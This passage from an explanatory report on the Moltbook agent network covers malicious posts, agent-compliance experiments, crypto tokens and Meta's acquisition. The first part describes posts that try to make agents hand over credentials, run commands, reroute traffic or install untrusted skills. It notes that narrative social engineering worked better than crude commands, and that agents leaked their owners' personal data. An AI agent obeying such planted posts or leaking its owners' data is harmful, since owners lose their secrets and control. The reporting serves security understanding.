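10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, found almost the same percentage using a different method. It used a language model to sort 228,684 posts and labeled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of those were in a "manipulative" category that included flattery and appeals to fear, where the model and human reviewers disagreed most often. The explicitly malicious share was 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, and a security expert reviewed the posts flagged for this category. The malicious posts included attempts to steal credentials and to make agents run commands, route their traffic through outside servers, or install untrusted skills. Many appeared in ordinary discussions of how agents work, so an agent could not avoid them by staying out of suspicious submolts.

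Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate that 7.2% of posts and comments are malicious. Their program labeled each item by its similarity to examples that people had already classified, and experts did not check every malicious result. A better estimate for posts that try to make an agent do something harmful is probably 1.5% to 3%, which is still a lot for an agent that reads dozens of posts a day.

### What the agents did when asked

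It is harder to find out how often agents obeyed. The researcher who posed as a bot worked for the security firm Tenable and described the experiment in *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026). The invitation to join a church came with an installation command, and other spam replies asked for a cryptocurrency wallet or promoted a marketplace. The researcher also asked agents to run a command, with "minimal success", though some gave away information. The researcher saw no sign that anyone was compromising agents in bulk.

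Zenity Labs had more success with a smaller request. According to The Decoder, its researchers posted links to their own website in several submolts, and within a week more than 1,000 agent endpoints from over 70 countries had visited. The researchers deliberately went no further. They also found that posts telling a story worked better than crude commands. This is consistent with *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which classed 31.9% of the attacks it found as social engineering, meaning persuasion or deception, and only 3.7% as prompt injection.

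The agents that followed a link showed that a stranger's post could make many agents contact an outside server, which is far less serious than handing over a password. The predictions were much worse. In Roytburg's report, the AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenClaw "a weaponized aerosol" and warned of a "chatbot transmitted disease" that would put any password typed on an infected machine at risk. Roytburg wrote that potentially millions of agents could act on one planted instruction. There were never that many active agents, and the mass theft of data through Moltbook posts remained a prediction, although malicious skills did infect computers.

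### What Schlicht proposed

Schlicht acknowledged that leaks were a problem. On TBPN he told listeners to "be careful" about putting an agent on Moltbook, and said the risks were "all gonna be, like, fixed". When a host asked about an agent that helps with taxes and then reveals its owner's income, he called privacy "super, super, super important" and said he was working on it. He admitted that bots might post things nobody wanted posted, but thought they were smart enough to mostly avoid doing so on their own.

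Tenable's researcher saw agents reveal their owners' first names, hobbies and computer equipment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found API keys, email addresses and IP addresses in public posts.

Schlicht compared his planned protection layer for posts to the screening of text and video on human social networks. It could catch an API key, which has a recognizable format. It would be worse at spotting a first name in one post and a hometown in another, and it could not detect what an agent sends to another site after reading a malicious post. Screening posts for planted instructions would face Willison's general objection to security filters, which is that attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. He considers stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade.

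Moltbook's later rules had mixed results. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that limits on new accounts, which began on February 8, cut the average agent's first-day activity by 88%. On February 25 the site began requiring agents to solve a math puzzle before a post became visible. The share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% over the following week. Moltbook had relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it did not keep spammers out.

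## Cryptocurrency tokens and the sale to Meta

Thirteen months before Moltbook, Schlicht built another AI project, YesNoError, in about a day, and it quickly became popular. It looks for mistakes in scientific papers and came with its own cryptocurrency token, YNE. A token is a unit of cryptocurrency that people can buy and sell, and by then anyone could create one in minutes.

### YesNoError

The idea came from an error in a widely reported October 2024 paper that warned of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen utensils. One of the paper's calculations was wrong by a factor of ten. Schlicht saw Ethan Mollick and the investor Marc Andreessen discussing on X how OpenAI's o1 model could find the error in about 30 seconds, and wondering what would happen if someone gave the model a thousand papers.

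Schlicht decided to aim for all 90 million papers ever published, as he explained in ChainStories' *How I built a multi million dollar startup in 24 hours* (2025). He created YNE by filling in a form on the website Pump.fun about five minutes before he announced the project. By his account, people traded $150 million of it on the first day. That figure counts every trade, including repeated trades of the same tokens, so it is not the amount YesNoError raised.

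Schlicht argued that no business would pay to check papers, because there was no obvious way to profit. A token could work a little like a prediction market, with its price showing whether people thought an agent for checking papers should exist. But prices can rise for other reasons, and in the same interview Schlicht said that poor technology may not matter to a token's price "if enough people are speculating on it".

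Schlicht worked out what holders could do with YNE only after it was trading. He planned to let them use it to have a particular paper checked and to vote on which topics came first, such as microplastics or long COVID. CoinDesk's *yesnoerror*, a page that tracks the token's price, lists requests for priority checks among its uses. Schlicht said YesNoError would definitely get to every paper, so holders would affect only the order. That is true only if the project has enough money to check them all. Heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports that a similar effort, the Black Spatula Project, spends at least 15 cents per paper. At 15 cents each, checking 90 million papers would cost $13.5 million.

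YesNoError checked more than 37,000 papers in its first two months. It runs several AI agents on each paper, each looking for a particular type of error, and then has a language model combine their findings. heise online reported that the project's website listed the papers it had flagged, although humans had yet to check most of them. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* reported that some researchers worried such tools would flag sound papers and damage their authors' reputations.

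Schlicht had tested the first version by emailing the researchers behind about 100 papers it had flagged, out of almost 10,000. He said 90% replied and nearly all confirmed the error. In one false alarm, the paper discussed an error in someone else's work, and the AI attributed it to the wrong authors.

These results are encouraging, but they come from Schlicht and cover mathematical errors, which are easier to confirm than flawed methods. Even a fairly accurate tool could harm many people at the scale he wanted. The first version flagged about 1% of papers, so a million papers would produce about 10,000 flags. If one in ten were wrong, roughly the false-alarm rate heise online gives for the Black Spatula Project, researchers would face false accusations over 1,000 sound papers. YesNoError planned to have experts check its findings through ResearchHub, a platform that pays reviewers in its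 own cryptocurrency.

By November 2026, all the YNE in existence was worth about $180,000. Speculation can raise or lower a token's price regardless of the project's quality, so the price is weak evidence of how well YesNoError works.

### The rise and fall of MOLT

A token called MOLT appeared around the same time as Moltbook. It is a memecoin, a token that people trade because of a joke or trend and that doesn't need a product behind it. MOLT runs on Base, a network owned by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

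During the early surge, ChainCatcher's *Data* reported that MOLT had risen 1,800% in 24 hours. It credited Andreessen, who had followed Moltbook's X account about 20 minutes earlier. In those 20 minutes, MOLT's market value (its price multiplied by the number of tokens) rose from about $8.5 million to $25 million. Andreessen's follow probably caused much of that jump. But MOLT's market value was $23.85 million at the time of the report, so an 1,800% rise means it had been about $1.3 million a day earlier and had already grown more than sixfold before he followed the account.

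MOLT peaked at $93 million and then fell 75%, DL News reported in *What Is Moltbook?*. On February 3 it was worth $25.7 million, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*. When Meta bought the site in March, the security firm CertiK recorded a 260% jump to $12 million, followed by a 35% fall. No report suggests that MOLT holders received anything from the sale. Ten months after the peak, CoinMarketCap's *Moltbook price* valued all 100 billion MOLT at about $209,000, with the price down 99.8% from its high.

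### Who issued it

The issuer of MOLT is not publicly known. Neither DL News nor The Defiant could confirm any connection with Moltbook's team, and Schlicht did not immediately respond to DL News. The name does not prove a connection, because strangers often name tokens after whatever is in the news. After Will Smith slapped Chris Rock at the 2022 Academy Awards, for example, someone launched a token called Will Smith Inu.

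The one reported link between Moltbook and the memecoin MOLT involved trading fees. Whoever launched MOLT used BankrBot, an AI tool for cryptocurrency. *A Reddit-like social network for AI agents is getting weird* (cryptonewz, 2026) reported that Moltbook's X account appeared to have begun interacting with MOLT, "even claiming the fees", but described MOLT and the other Moltbook memecoins as unaffiliated with the project.

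Both statements could be true, because the person who launches a token can direct its fees to someone else. This happened with CLAWD, a token named after an AI agent belonging to Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation. Griffith said that neither he nor the agent had launched it, but whoever did had assigned all the trading fees to the agent. If Moltbook's account did claim MOLT's fees, Moltbook made some money from the trading, but that would not show who issued the token. It is also not known whether Schlicht held any MOLT or endorsed it.

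### Why tokens gave people a reason to stage posts

Moltbook set off a rush to create tokens. On February 2 a record 21,870 appeared on Clanker, a service for launching tokens on Base. Another service, Clawnch, let agents on Moltbook launch tokens and collect fees when people traded them. By February 3 agents had used it to launch more than 8,600 tokens and had earned over $1.3 million, The Defiant reported. That is about $150 per token, though a few popular tokens may have earned most of the money.

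An owner who controlled an agent's wallet therefore had a reason to make the agent famous. Trading generated fees whether the token's price rose or fell, so the owner only needed people to trade. A strange or frightening post that spread on X could attract traders. Anyone who had bought a Moltbook memecoin early could also profit by staging such a post and selling when the price rose.

This motive makes staged posts more likely in general, but it can't show which ones people staged. Platformer did find cryptocurrency promoters manipulating the site in its first week. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that researchers confirmed a person had used the exposed database to publish, under an agent's name, the famous post proposing a secret language for agents. But it does not name the researchers, and neither Wiz nor O'Reilly reported that anyone had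 misused the database in this way.

Other token posts contained a short piece of code meant to "mint", or create, units of a token under a scheme called mbc-20, whether or not anyone read them. ClawKit, a site that lists skills for OpenClaw agents, says these posts make up about 96% of active traffic in the feed. The figure is undated and comes from a description promoting a filter that removes them. It may be accurate for a bad period, but it is far above the spam rates that Zerhoudi and colleagues found in late February.

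### What Meta bought

Meta announced on March 10, 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, which was then six weeks old. It did not disclose the price. Schlicht had given the role of founder to an agent, Clawd Clawderberg, but by the time of the sale he and Ben Parr were described as Moltbook's co-founders. The two men were to start work on March 16 at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI unit led by Alexandr Wang.

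The law firm Goodwin says it advised Octane AI on the sale, so Octane AI probably owned at least part of Moltbook. If it did, its investors may have shared in the proceeds. The terms are private, so how much anyone received is not publicly known.

In a statement, Meta praised Moltbook's way of "connecting agents through an always-on directory". Meta executive Vishal Shah described "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners" in an internal post obtained by Axios, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*.

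A registry like this could be useful when agents that belong to different people need to deal with each other. Suppose your agent gets a message from another agent that claims to represent your dentist and wants to move an appointment. Before sharing your calendar, your agent could look up that agent and see who is responsible for it. Schlicht had planned a similar identity system for agents, modeled on Facebook's login system, so Meta already had experience with a version for people.

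But Moltbook did not have a reliable registry. Claiming an agent through X did not prove the owner's identity or that the agent wrote its own posts. In early February, owners had verified only about 1% of registered agents. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter called 3rodents asked what technology Meta was talking about and at first could find only a connection to X accounts.

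### Hiring, publicity and Bosworth's indifference

Another commenter in the same discussion guessed that Meta mainly wanted to hire the founders, since OpenAI had just hired Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw. A third thought Meta was paying to stay relevant after spending tens of billions of dollars on a virtual world nobody wanted. These are anonymous guesses, but Cyprus Mail also described the purchase as part of a race for AI talent and technology.

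The public terms fit the hiring explanation well. Both founders went to work for Meta, which named no product that would use Moltbook. Meta also had little reason to pay much for the code, since AI had written it in a few days and could easily rewrite it. Moltbook's fame would have been harder to reproduce, but there is no direct evidence that Meta was buying publicity.

Meta may have wanted both the founders and the directory. When OpenAI hired Steinberger, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Steinberger would work on personal agents that interact with each other "to do very useful things for people", according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Meta described much the same goal. Schlicht and Parr had little secure technology to show, but they had persuaded thousands of people to connect their agents to a shared network,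 which few others had done. Altman had said that Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not.

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had said in an Instagram question-and-answer session in February that he did not find Moltbook "particularly interesting". The bots had learned from human writing, he said, so it was no surprise that "they talk like us", as quoted in TelecomLive's *Meta’s CTO*. He was more amused by the humans who were sneaking onto the site and pretending to be bots.

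Bosworth was indifferent to the agents' conversations, but Meta said it bought Moltbook for the way it connected agents to each other and to their owners, so the two positions are compatible. The impostors who amused him are a problem that any registry of agents would have to solve.

### Moltbook under Meta

At the time of the sale, The Decoder reported that existing users could keep using Moltbook temporarily, which suggested that the site would eventually close. It was still running in late 2026.

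On June 6, Moltbook listed 2,895,874 registered agents, nearly twice as many as in early February. It described 206,839 of them as human-verified, about 13 times the number of verified accounts O'Reilly reported after the database exposure, if both figures measure the same thing. The other 93% of agents in what Shah had called a registry of verified agents were not listed as human-verified.

The growing total also hides the steep fall in weekly active agents that De Marzo and colleagues found. An account can stay registered long after its agent stops visiting, so the total can keep rising while fewer agents use the site.

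It is unclear what Schlicht has worked on since joining Meta, or whether any of its products use Moltbook's directory. At the time of the sale, The Next Web suggested that Moltbook might contribute to the AI characters on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta had announced no such plan.
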